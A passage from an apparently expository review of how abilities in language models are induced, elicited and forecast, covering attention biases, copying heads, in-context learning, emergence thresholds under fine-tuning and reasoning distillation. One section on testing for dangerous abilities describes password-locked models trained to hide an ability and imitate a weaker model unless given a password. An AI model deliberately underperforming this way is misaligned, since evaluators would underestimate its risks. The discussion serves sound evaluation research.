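A model that uses only seven of the eight relevant bits does no better than chance. With $S = 16$ and $s = 8$, each output bit could depend on any of 12,870 subsets, and ordinary training made almost no progress in 10,000 steps. The researchers then added $c \cdot A$ to the scores $q_i \cdot k_j$ before the exponential, which multiplies the relative weight of every correct position by $e^c$. If attention starts out uniform over 16 positions and three are correct, a bias of $c = 3$ raises their combined share from 19% to 82%. With the bias, the model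 that had stalled learned the task in under 1,000 steps.

The second task used cellular automata, in which a row of coloured cells is updated in steps and each cell's next colour depends on three neighbouring cells in the current row. The model is given 16 successive rows and must infer which of 256 rules produced them. The attention pattern it needs always covers the same small window, but the window is harder to find when rows are longer. At 512 cells per row, no model made progress in 10,000 steps. With attention biased towards the window, the loss began to fall after about 100 steps, however long the rows were.

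Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, explain why length matters so much. When attention starts out uniform over $T$ tokens, the one relevant token gets a weight of only $1/T$, so it contributes almost nothing to what the model learns from each example. Once the model has learned a little about how to use that token, attending to it more improves predictions, and the added attention speeds up further learning. In their simplified model, the length of the plateau is roughly proportional to $T\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions of each token. Ordinary small transformers followed the same trend with different exponents.

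These experiments show that finding the right attention pattern was the obstacle on these tasks and that the remaining computation was easy to learn. But using this method to induce an ability requires knowing the pattern beforehand, which is a serious drawback. In the linear map, $A$ is practically the whole solution. The training curves also come from models with the bias switched on, so they don't show whether the models would attend correctly without it. Baherwani and colleagues point out that language has no single correct pattern, and that their synthetic patterns depend on position whereas copying depends on content. They also note that the Pythia models they studied have under a billion parameters and only elementary skills. They suggest distilling attention maps from a stronger model, which would remove the need to write the pattern down.

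### Writing the copying heads in by hand

The copying mechanism is understood well enough that nobody has to specify an attention pattern for each text. Fittschen and colleagues wrote the mechanism directly into the weights of an untrained model with 127 million parameters. They gave it three first-layer heads that pass on each token's identity, two previous-token heads, four copying heads, and a constant signal that lets later heads attend by position, and left the rest random. Before any training, the copying heads put 74–81% of their attention on the correct token in repeated random sequences.

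The hand-built model was compared with a "donor" model that had been trained on 100 million words of English and then had its vocabulary-specific weights reset. After 30 million words of further training, the hand-built model reached a perplexity of 70.5, the donor 70.9 and a randomly initialised model 88.4. (Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.) The hand-built circuit used measurements from the donor but none of its weights, so knowledge of English can't explain the gain. In a separate test, transplanting only the donor's first layer and six circuit heads into a random model recovered 79% of the donor's advantage, compared with 37% for the same first layer and six random heads.

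This is about as direct as inducing an ability can be, but it mainly helped early in training. Randomly initialised models formed their own copying heads after about 15 to 30 million words. The English donor's perplexity was 45% lower than theirs after 10 million words of training and about 1% lower after 300 million. Fittschen and colleagues tested the hand-built version only at 30 million words and measured only perplexity, so we don't know whether it also helps with tasks that need more than copying.

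### Producing in-context learning through the training data

One such task is in-context learning, which means picking up a new task or label from examples in the prompt. Few-shot prompting relies on this ability. Copying heads are plausibly part of the mechanism, since an example followed by its label has the same form as "b c". Developers normally can't edit attention maps for this purpose, but they can choose the training data.

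Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, studied which properties of training data lead to in-context learning. They used Omniglot, which contains 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. Each training sequence showed eight labelled drawings and then a ninth for the model to label. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so a model could succeed by memorising the labels. In some sequences, called bursty, the ninth drawing's character had already appeared three times, so a model could also succeed by copying the label from the context. A second character also appeared three times, so the model could not rely on giving the most common label. The test used characters kept out of training, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned afresh each time.

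Models learned in context only when the data was bursty and contained many rare characters. Increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 helped, and so did giving each character several possible labels or more varied drawings. Each of these changes makes memorising harder or less useful. Recurrent networks, an older architecture, didn't learn in context from the same data. Models that learned in context were usually poor at remembering labels, and vice versa. But when the frequency of the $n$-th most common character was proportional to $1/n$, roughly as with words in natural language, models memorised the common characters and used context to label new ones.

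The ability did not always last. Chan and colleagues had stopped after 500,000 training steps. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) reports that in-context learning disappeared when training continued much longer in the same setting, even though the training loss was still falling and reading the context would have solved every training example. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) found a milder decline on Omniglot, with some ability left after millions of steps, and no decline in a synthetic task. According to that paper, in-context learning should fade when memorised knowledge ends up giving better predictions. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) found that a hybrid strategy, which uses both the context and memorised labels, replaces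 in-context learning. The two strategies compete but share internal parts, and in their setup in-context learning could not emerge quickly without the slower hybrid. They used this understanding to find a setup in which in-context learning persists.

Repetition in the training data can also make the ability appear sooner. Zucchet and colleagues trained small models to recall which token had been paired with a given one earlier in the sequence. Repeating the relevant pair within a sequence made the ability appear up to four times sooner, and using some pairs more often across the training set made it appear up to twice as soon, even when the test contained no repetition. With too much repetition, the models learned a shortcut instead, such as answering with the most frequent partner.

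### Adding synthetic text to pretraining

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, estimated how much each sample of real training text contributed to the formation of copying heads in Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. The most influential samples were highly repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX and strings of junk. Removing these samples (at most 10% of the data) delayed the heads' formation, and repeating them sped it up, while removing or repeating random samples had little effect. Adding synthetic text with the same structure raised the heads' scores by 10–16% by the time the researchers stopped adding it. But runs with the influential samples removed or repeated eventually reached similar scores, so these samples affected when the heads formed but not how strong they became.

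In these experiments, in-context learning rose and fell with the heads, but it was measured by how much better a model predicts late tokens in a text than early ones, which copying alone can improve. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, used more demanding tests. They mixed snippets of 20 random tokens, each repeated once, into the pretraining text of models with up to a billion parameters, and kept total computation equal. The two smaller models formed copying heads in earlier layers than they did with natural text alone. But scores on standard few-shot benchmarks barely changed, and on simple tasks such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list, the billion-parameter model trained only on natural text was clearly the best.

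They then removed the strongest 2% of copying heads in each layer and measured the relative drop on those simple tasks:

| Parameters | Perplexity, natural text only | Perplexity, with copy snippets | Drop without copying heads, natural text only | Drop without copying heads, with copy snippets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | 21.8 | 25.8 | 22.6% | 4.9% |
| 0.5 billion | 16.0 | 17.9 | 14.6% | 10.3% |
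| 1 billion | 14.1 | 14.9 | 19.5% | 14.5% |

Models trained only on natural text depended more on their copying heads. The snippets apparently produced copying heads without making them central to how the model learns from examples. Sabry and Belz acknowledge that some of the difference may come from the natural text that the snippets displaced. Either way, a developer who checks only whether the expected heads formed could wrongly conclude that the training induced in-context learning.

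Another approach, "pre-pretraining", trains a model on an artificial language, such as strings of matching brackets, before any natural text. Baherwani and colleagues tried this on models with 160 million parameters. The ability to complete a repeated word emerged earlier across four seeds, but the ability to continue numbered lists did not consistently emerge earlier, and no model learned to copy a whole sequence, with or without pre-pretraining. In *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026) re-tested a reported 33% reduction in training tokens, using six languages and three runs per setup. Among their smallest models, pre-pretraining helped in all three runs for 20 of 48 setups, hurt in all three for 6, and gave mixed results for 22. English did best, with consistent gains in seven of its eight setups.

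Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, found that part of the benefit of synthetic practice came from a weak baseline. They reproduced a 5.4% improvement in perplexity from practice on cellular automata. When they changed the scale of the initial random embeddings, the model without practice improved by 9.0% and the gap closed. With better initial weights, extra synthetic practice still helped when only 50 or 100 million tokens of natural text followed, but not when a billion did. When the practice used part of a fixed computing budget, it never gave a lower loss on natural text than spending the whole budget on natural text, even if that meant repeating the same 100 million tokens. The models began to lose the practised skill as soon as natural text replaced the synthetic data. Mixing in synthetic data throughout training preserved the skill, but did not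 reliably make the models better at natural language.

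## Exam questions and school mathematics: fine-tuning moves the threshold to weaker models

Nobody knows exactly which internal parts a model needs to answer exam questions or do school mathematics, so researchers can't write these abilities into its weights as they can with copying. They can still fine-tune the model on examples of the task. When Snell and colleagues did this with models that had scored at chance, some began to succeed, and with more examples, weaker models did too. The pattern was regular enough that they used it to forecast when stronger models would succeed at the same task without fine-tuning.

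### How the threshold moves

The models were from OpenLLaMA, an open reproduction of Meta's LLaMA, with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. Checkpoints saved during training served as a series of gradually more capable models. The four benchmarks were MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, in which the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical. Under few-shot prompting, the 3-billion model stayed at or near chance on all four throughout its training, while the two larger models rose above chance before their training ended.

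Snell and colleagues describe each benchmark with a line that is flat and then climbs:

$$\text{score}(L) = A \cdot \max(E - L,\ 0) + B$$

Here $L$ is the model's pretraining loss, $E$ is the threshold loss below which the score starts to rise, $B$ is the score at chance, and $A$ is the number of points gained for each nat below the threshold. Suppose, using illustrative rather than measured values, that $A$ is 40 points per nat, $B$ is 0 and $L$ is 2.0. If the few-shot threshold is 1.9, the model's loss is 0.1 nats above it and the model scores 0. If fine-tuning moves the threshold to 2.2, the same model's loss is 0.2 nats below it and the model scores 8 points.

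In the real experiments, fine-tuning moved the threshold towards weaker models, and more examples moved it further. Models of different sizes but equal loss shifted together. On CoLA, the full training set moved the threshold so far that every checkpoint was past it.

MMLU has no proper training set, so Snell and colleagues fine-tuned models on its test questions and measured performance on its separate validation questions. The models could not simply repeat memorised answers, but the result calls for some caution because they had practised on questions from the same collection, in the same subjects and style.

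Fine-tuning can also teach trivial features of a task. On GSM8K, always giving the most common answer from the training problems gets 2.6% of the test problems right. To allow for this, Snell and colleagues tried adding a constant to the scores of fine-tuned models, which raises the flat part of the line without moving the threshold. If that constant were 2 points in the example above, the fine-tuned model would score 10, and only 8 of those points would come from the shift in threshold. The constant made little difference to their forecasts.

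### Forecasting from models that fail

Someone who has only weak models can't see the few-shot threshold, because all the models score at chance. But they can see where the threshold lies after fine-tuning. Snell and colleagues found that it follows what they call an emergence law:

$$E(D) = k\,(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$$

$D$ is the number of fine-tuning examples, and $k$, $\alpha$ and $C$ are constants fitted to the results. The forecast comes from treating a few-shot prompt as a very small fine-tuning set and setting $D$ to the number of examples in the prompt.

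If $\alpha = 1$, every tenfold change in data moves the threshold by the same amount. Suppose the best available model has a loss of 2.0, and the threshold is 2.2 after 5,000 examples and 2.1 after 500. Each tenfold cut in data lowers the threshold by 0.1, so for a prompt with 5 examples the law predicts a threshold of 1.9. The developer can then expect few-shot success from a model with a loss below 1.9, without having trained one.

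To fit the law, they used only the 3-billion model, with six to nine checkpoints per benchmark. They fine-tuned each checkpoint on the full training data and on random subsets, the smallest often only a few hundred examples. The larger models served to check the forecasts:

| Benchmark | Forecast threshold (nats) | Actual threshold (nats) | Longest lead in training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.855 | 1.814 | 4.3 times |
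| GSM8K | 2.006 | 1.984 | 3.9 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.830 | 1.827 | 1.9 times |
| CoLA | 1.769 | 1.833 | 2.3 times |

The lead in the last column is the ratio of the computation used by the first model past the threshold to that used by the best model in the earliest successful forecast. For MMLU, the lead is 4.3.

All four forecasts fell within 0.1 nats of the actual threshold, the margin that counted as success. This margin is fairly generous, since 0.1 nats separates the 13-billion-parameter model from the 34-billion-parameter one in Meta's LLaMA 2 series, whose models all trained on the same amount of text. The leads are also short compared with the factor of a thousand that OpenAI reported for GPT-4, although OpenAI was extrapolating abilities that had already begun to improve in smaller models.

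The forecasts were sensitive to the choice of data. For CommonsenseQA, the error was 0.003 nats with all the data but 0.985 nats without the last checkpoint, which makes the forecast useless. Snell and colleagues drew two random samples at each subset size. The CommonsenseQA error was 1.557 nats with only the first sample and 0.035 with only the second. For MMLU, leaving out the two largest subset sizes produced an error of about 1 nat. A developer making a real forecast would not know the true threshold, so they could not calculate these errors to tell a good fit from a bad one.

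The stated uncertainty was also too small. For both MMLU and CoLA, the actual threshold fell outside the method's 90% probability range. On CoLA, the ability appeared in weaker models than that range allowed, which is the more worrying direction if the ability is dangerous.

### A forecast for programming

Snell and colleagues also tried a harder task, the programming benchmark APPS. The LLaMA 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters solved 0.04% of its problems, and the 70-billion model solved 0.16%. Fine-tuning again moved the threshold to weaker models. The law put the few-shot threshold about 0.15 nats below the 70-billion model's loss. They estimated that a model would need roughly 325 billion parameters to reach it, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. A second way of estimating the uncertainty widened the range to 225–830 billion.

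Nobody can check this forecast without a model of that size trained on LLaMA 2's data, which is proprietary. The forecast also relies on a curve relating loss to model size that was fitted to only four models. The study's evidence that fine-tuning shifts the threshold on a hard task in large models is stronger than its evidence for the forecast.

The researchers also tested whether the law could help choose between sets of pretraining data. A second OpenLLaMA series had been trained on a different mixture of text. Losses on different training texts aren't comparable, so the researchers measured both series on a third text. Using data from only the 3-billion-parameter models, they correctly predicted that the second series would pass the MMLU threshold earlier, with errors well below 0.1 nats for both series.

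### Limits of loss as a yardstick

The emergence law depends on the link between pretraining loss and ability that Du and colleagues reported for models trained on the same data. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues cite evidence that the link holds even when the architectures differ. It can fail when the training data differ. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes an experiment that trained Llama 2 further with and without English in the mixture. Without English, abilities that depend on learning from the prompt got worse, but the loss curve did not show this. Including English for just the first 10% of the further training restored them.

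A rival forecasting method, from *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, replaces general loss with measures tied to the task. It runs expert-written solutions through a model and records, at each token, how well the model's predictions agree with the expert's choice, such as how often the expert's token is among the model's top five. A model that can't solve a problem alone may still assign high probability to the expert's next step when given the previous ones. The method requires no fine-tuning, and the model doesn't have to write a solution. It forecast accuracy across an 18-fold increase in compute with about half the error of existing alternatives.

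That range is longer than the emergence law's fourfold lead, but the two numbers are not directly comparable, because one method forecasts accuracy and the other forecasts when accuracy will rise above chance. The same work also ranked 18 reasoning models from six families on difficult benchmarks. General loss had a rank correlation of only 0.36 with their performance, compared with 0.81 for the best combination of task measures, so it is a poor guide for comparing models from different developers.

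### What exam practice teaches

To answer an MMLU question, a model must at least know the fact and be able to choose among lettered options. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, found that much of the difference between models on this benchmark is due to their ability to choose among lettered options.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models, which have no separate fine-tuning stage, ranging from 70 million to 70 billion parameters. Models from after November 2023 outscored older ones trained with the same amount of computation by 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Since about that time, developers have reported practices such as adding instructions and worked answers to the pretraining text. The researchers call this training on the test task. It differs from cheating because it doesn't require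 the actual test questions.

To measure the effect of practice, the researchers gave every model the same practice before testing it. They used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems with solutions for GSM8K. Both gaps fell to half a point, which was not statistically significant. The researchers also created the gap deliberately by giving the practice only to older models. The practised models beat unpractised copies by about 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, and further practice for both groups removed the difference again.

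Practice also lowered the threshold of emergence, the amount of pretraining compute at which MMLU scores begin to rise. Among the older models, the threshold was about $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations before practice, $5.6 \times 10^{21}$ after 6,400 practice questions, $1.1 \times 10^{21}$ after 16,000, and $5.6 \times 10^{20}$ after 64,000. That is a 23-fold reduction, roughly from the scale of Pythia 6.9B to that of Pythia 410M. Scores also became easier to predict, as a straight line against the logarithm of compute explained 63% of the variation before practice and 95% afterwards.

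These results support the shift that Snell and colleagues reported. They cover many more model families, and the fine-tuning didn't use MMLU's own questions. They don't test the formula for forecasting the few-shot threshold.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues changed the format of the questions to separate knowledge from exam technique. In a cloze test, the model doesn't see the options. Instead, researchers check which answer's full text the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. The newer models' advantage on MMLU almost disappeared in this format. On ARC Challenge and the common-sense test HellaSwag, older and newer models did about equally well in the usual cloze format, but the newer models led by 11 to 12 points when the same questions were multiple-choice. Memorised test questions would not explain why the lead depends on the format.

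*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) found a similar order within a model's training. The model became competent at completing a sentence with a fact after about 70,000 steps, at answering an open question after 85,000, and at choosing the fact from a list of options after 99,000. It took much longer to become competent at checking whether a statement was true.

Much of the MMLU gain from fine-tuning therefore seems to come from learning to answer multiple-choice questions, which lets the model show knowledge it gained in pretraining. Scores after practice still rose steadily with pretraining compute, as we would expect if practice on other tests had added little knowledge. Fine-tuning may teach the model the narrow skill of answering such questions, but it elicits knowledge the model already had, so the jump in MMLU scores does not mark when models learned the material.

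### The harder case of mathematics

The same explanation is less certain for GSM8K. Its problems have no answer options for a model to become familiar with, and no one has a cloze version that tests the knowledge separately. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned the models on about 200 million tokens, repeated three times. That is small compared with pretraining but could be enough to teach a model how to solve school mathematics problems. If it did, older and newer models would perform similarly because they had learned from the same data, and the result would be little evidence of what the older models could do before fine-tuning.

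Snell and colleagues used far less data. They fine-tuned on the worked solutions supplied with GSM8K and saw the threshold shift with subsets of a few hundred examples. This makes it more likely that the models already had some of the ability. A model can pass the threshold and still be bad at mathematics. Three of the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints were past the few-shot threshold but scored below 3%, about what a model gets by always guessing the most common answer.

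A more recent experiment used almost no outside information. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, worked with Qwen2.5-Math models and versions that others had fine-tuned for reasoning. In published results, the 7-billion-parameter base model scored on average 27 percentage points below its fine-tuned versions. Wang and Heckel then gave every model two rounds of reinforcement learning. In the first, the model practised on a single problem with a known answer. In the second, it answered each benchmark question many times and was rewarded when an answer matched its own most common answer, even if that answer was wrong.

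After this, the gap nearly vanished. The second round gives a model no correct answers, so it can only strengthen what the model already tends to produce. Wang and Heckel also trained on half of a benchmark and tested on the other half, and the scores were almost the same, which makes overfitting to particular questions unlikely. For these models, most of the apparent gain from fine-tuning came from eliciting abilities they already had.

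One group, the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, kept its lead. These models had learned from the written reasoning of a stronger model, and their lead suggests that imitating a strong teacher added something the base model did not have. The gains from fine-tuning also shrank substantially in the Llama models that Wang and Heckel tested. But their main comparison used base models already specialised in mathematics, so it is weaker evidence about the older general models that scored near zero on GSM8K.

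### How much of a change the model needs

The size of the change needed to move the threshold is further evidence of whether fine-tuning reveals an ability or builds one. On MMLU, Snell and colleagues found that putting five examples in the prompt moved the threshold no more than giving none. Prefix tuning, which leaves the model's weights alone and trains a short sequence of vectors that acts as an artificial prompt, improved models that were already past the threshold but had practically no effect on those that weren't. By contrast, the smallest possible LoRA adapter moved the threshold about as far as training every weight. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, such an adapter has only 8,192 trained numbers.

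The success of such a small adapter is easier to explain if most of the ability is already in the model. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that when an ability is latent, training thousands to tens of thousands of parameters can recover 95% of the gain from full fine-tuning. Even the smallest adapter has more parameters than that when it is applied to every layer of a large model, so its success is consistent with elicitation but doesn't prove it. It is also odd that a trained prompt can't bring out the ability at all if it is latent. Snell and colleagues leave open whether fine-tuning brings out an existing ability or speeds up a change that further pretraining would have produced.

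In much smaller models, other researchers have tried to measure the two contributions separately. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, trained models to identify who did what to whom in a sentence. In one condition they froze the main body of the pretrained model and trained only its input embeddings and a simple output layer, so that most of any success had to come from pretraining. They compared this with full fine-tuning and with a frozen model whose main body had never been trained. The scores measure how closely the model's answer overlaps with the right one:

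| Parameters, without embeddings | Untrained body, frozen | Pretrained body, frozen | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 24.2 | 36.4 | 44.6 |
| 3.2 million | 25.3 | 39.6 | 53.3 |
| 18.9 million | 25.5 | 43.6 | 63.8 |
| 56.7 million | 26.1 | 44.7 | 65.8 |

Pretraining accounted for about 60% of the total gain in the smallest model and 47% in the largest. The larger models had more of the ability before fine-tuning and also gained more from it. A simple output layer can miss information that the model stores in a complicated form, so these figures may overstate how much fine-tuning added. Still, the experiment shows that a single improvement can be partly elicitation and partly acquisition.

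### Fine-tuning before ruling out an ability

This matters for anyone who tests a model for a dangerous ability and finds nothing. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes two common ways to run such tests. A developer can prompt a helpful-only version of the model, which is trained to follow instructions without refusing, or fine-tune the model on the specific dangerous task. Prompting is more convenient because developers can use the same helpful-only model for many tests.

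If the MMLU results carry over to dangerous abilities, prompting could miss a lot. A model might score at chance however the tester words the prompt, then succeed after fine-tuning on a modest set of examples. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* also warns that simple prompting often fails to bring out everything a model can do, and treats fine-tuning as a more robust method. To study when fine-tuning is sufficient, it uses models trained to hide an ability. These models perform well if the prompt contains a password and imitate a much weaker model if it doesn't, so the researchers know in advance which ability is hidden.

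Models that nobody has trained to hide anything can also score low because a task is unfamiliar. Wang and Heckel tested base models on a medical benchmark that requires diagnosing patients from their history, examinations and test results. The models did poorly at first, but after the two rounds of reinforcement learning, with one labelled case, their accuracy was comparable to that of human doctors.

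Failure after fine-tuning is stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability, but how strong depends on the quality of the fine-tuning. Wang and Heckel fine-tuned one small Qwen model on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets, and its accuracy on mathematics problems varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset used. A tester who used only the worst dataset would have considerably underestimated the model. Snell and colleagues add that fine-tuning on one task may help less when the work combines many skills, as it does for agents. An evaluator may then have no suitable examples of the whole task, and success on its separate parts would not show whether the model can combine them.

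## Step-by-step reasoning: teaching small models to imitate large ones

Most school mathematics problems take several steps, and a model can do much better on them if it writes out the steps before answering. In 2022 this seemed to work only for very large models. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) prompted models with eight solved problems, showing either just the answers or a chain of thought before each answer. On GSM8K, adding the chains raised the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3's score from 15.6% to 46.9%, but lowered the 6.7-billion version's score from 4.0% to 2.4%. The smaller models wrote fluent chains that made no logical sense.

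Wei, Wang and colleagues concluded that the technique starts to help at about 100 billion parameters. In their paper on emergent abilities, Wei and colleagues classed it as emergent, extending the term to techniques that help only once a model is large enough. The threshold was approximate, since PaLM with 62 billion parameters already improved from 9.6% to 29.9% with it.

Chain-of-thought reasoning helped because of the content of the steps, not just the extra text. LaMDA with 137 billion parameters scored 14.3% with a normal chain of thought. It scored about 6.4%, the same as with no reasoning, when it wrote a row of dots instead of reasoning or gave its reasoning after the answer.

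### Fine-tuning on a larger model's solutions

Within a year, several groups had got small models to reason in steps by fine-tuning them on solutions written by large ones. This is a form of distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". In *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*, Ho, Schmid and Yun (2022) had a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model answer training questions after the prompt "Let's think step by step". They discarded solutions with a wrong final answer and fine-tuned students with 0.3, 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters on the rest. This filter checked only the final answer, so faulty reasoning could get through. In one set of questions about dates, 27.6% of the teacher's correct answers had this problem.

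On MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, the 6.7-billion-parameter student scored 5% when prompted to reason step by step. Fine-tuning on answers alone raised this to 15%, and fine-tuning on the teacher's solutions raised it to 33%. With 64 different solutions to each training question, it reached 53%. The gains varied a lot between tasks. On GSM8K, fine-tuning on solutions was barely better than fine-tuning on answers alone (6.8% against 6.1%), and on CommonsenseQA it was much worse (57% against 76%). But even the smallest student could track a coin through a series of flips with 99% accuracy, compared with 93% for its teacher.

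Magister, Mallinson and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching Small Language Models to Reason*, had more success on GSM8K. Their student, Google's 11-billion-parameter T5, scored 8.1% after fine-tuning on answers and 22.0% after fine-tuning on 5,337 solutions by PaLM. Correcting the student's arithmetic with a calculator raised the score to 38.2%, so many of its errors were in calculation rather than in planning the steps. Li, Hessel and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Chain-of-Thought Distillation*, extended the method to common-sense questions and to students with as few as 125 million parameters. They too found that sampling many solutions to each question was important.

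### Better mathematics, worse at everything else

Fu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Specializing Smaller Language Models towards Multi-Step Reasoning*, measured what such training costs. They fine-tuned FlanT5 models, versions of T5 that already follow instructions, on about 130,000 correct GSM8K solutions from a GPT-3.5 model. They then tested the students on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 26 varied reasoning tasks, with chain-of-thought prompts:

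| Parameters | GSM8K before | GSM8K after | BIG-Bench Hard before | BIG-Bench Hard after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 3.0% | 13.4% | 25.9% | 0.1% |
| 760 million | 6.9% | 20.2% | 30.9% | 0.3% |
| 3 billion | 13.5% | 22.4% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
| 11 billion | 16.1% | 27.1% | 41.8% | 0.0% |

During training, the 11-billion model's score on BIG-Bench Hard questions that it answered directly fell from 47.4% to 19.6%. Fu and colleagues explain this by limited capacity, arguing that a small model can improve at one thing by getting worse at others. I doubt this is the whole explanation. The chain-of-thought score fell to zero near the start of training, while the mathematics score was still rising, and guessing on multiple-choice questions would score above zero. The student models may have stopped giving usable answers to anything but mathematics problems, in which case mixing other tasks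 into the training data might have prevented much of the loss.

Fu and colleagues also questioned whether chain-of-thought reasoning is emergent. After training, the accuracy of their small models rose steadily with the logarithm of model size, with no flat stretch. Ho and colleagues were more cautious, noting that success after fine-tuning does not disprove emergence. That seems right, because the original threshold applied to prompted models. Fine-tuning moved the threshold to smaller models, as Snell and colleagues later found more generally for GSM8K.

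### Small reasoning models since DeepSeek-R1

The small models trained in 2022 and 2023 learned short solutions. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had learned through reinforcement learning to write very long chains of thought, in which it checks its work and abandons approaches that fail. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company then fine-tuned smaller Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 samples generated with R1. It did not apply reinforcement learning to these smaller models. The usual test was AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students, with 30 problems a year. On the 2024 problems, the fine-tuned Qwen models with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters scored 28.9%, 55.5%, 69.7% and 72.6%. R1 scored 79.8%, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which does not reason at length, scored 9.3%.

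A larger student can learn from much less data. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025), training on 17,000 examples from R1 raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on the same problems from 16.7% to 56.7%. Training only a LoRA adapter worked about as well as training all the weights.

By 2026, small models had matched very large ones in competition mathematics. A 4-billion-parameter student in *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026) scored 83.3% on AIME 2025. *VibeThinker-3B* (2026) reports that a 3-billion-parameter model scored 94.3% on AIME 2026, comparable to Kimi K2.5, which has more than a trillion parameters. Sina's *刚刚，面壁智能开源端侧新王炸！2.5B 的速度，IMO & CMO 金牌的脑子* (December 2026) reports that a model small enough to run on a phone, from the Chinese company ModelBest, scored 123 out of 126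 on the Chinese Mathematical Olympiad.

Imitation explains only part of this. VibeThinker-3B's training combined fine-tuning with reinforcement learning and a round of distillation from its own outputs. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists a model made by applying reinforcement learning to the 1.5-billion-parameter R1 student, which raised its AIME 2024 score from 28.9% to 43.1%.

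Small models also still hold less factual knowledge than large ones. The 1.5-billion-parameter R1 student easily beat GPT-4o on AIME but scored only 33.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, where GPT-4o scored 49.9%. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, similarly found that Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B matched GPT-5's overall score but were far behind it on factual knowledge. This gap differs from the loss that Fu and colleagues measured, since a small model has less room for facts whether or not it is trained to reason.

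### Style, structure and content

A student could learn to sound like its teacher without learning to reason. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) found that a student of R1 used logical connectors and human-sounding expressions about as often as R1 did. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) found that distillation changed the probabilities of words such as "wait", "but" and "let" the most. These results show that students copy style, but they don't show whether the style explains the higher scores.

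Li, Cao and colleagues tested this by damaging the training solutions in different ways. They started with 4,618 correct solutions from QwQ-32B-Preview, another reasoning model, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the 32-billion Qwen student on each altered version. The scores are averages over four mathematics tests:

| Training solutions | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (original student) | 56.7% |
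| Correct and unaltered | 66.3% |
| Replaced by solutions with wrong answers | 63.1% |
| Words such as "wait" and "but" removed with their sentences | 63.0% |
| 70% of digits made random | 62.0% |
| All digits made random | 2.7% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| 67% of steps deleted | 53.5% |

The student trained on solutions with deleted steps is the clearest case of copied style. It used reasoning words 45 times as often as the original model and wrote nine times as much, but scored lower. Students whose training solutions had the reasoning words removed still kept most of the gain. The students therefore learned something about how steps follow from one another, and the reasoning words were mostly a side effect.

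Li, Cao and colleagues conclude that the structure of the solutions matters but the content of individual steps hardly does. The evidence that content hardly matters is weaker than it looks. A solution with a wrong final answer can still be mostly correct. When 70% of the digits are replaced at random, the correct digit still appears in any given place 37% of the time and each of the others only 7%, so the student can still learn which digit is most likely to be right. When every digit is random, the student can no longer learn this, and its score collapses. The tests are also small, and three AIME problems account for most of the 3.2-point loss from training on wrong answers.

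Other work supports the more modest conclusion that students tolerate errors in otherwise coherent reasoning. *Deconstructing Long Chain-of-Thought* (2025) found that removing redundant approaches from the training solutions helped, but removing mistaken approaches and calculation errors brought no further benefit. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) found that flawed solutions were still effective training data as long as the pattern of reasoning was intact. One such solution starts a product at the wrong number and gets the wrong answer, but correctly uses the fact that neighbouring factors cancel and works through them in order.

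The order of the steps matters because the student model uses earlier steps to produce later ones. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) uses this to protect a model from imitation. It rewrites the model's reasoning so that each intermediate conclusion comes before the steps that justify it. People can still follow the argument, but a student trained on it has to produce conclusions before working them out, which chains of thought were meant to avoid.

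### Unfamiliar problems

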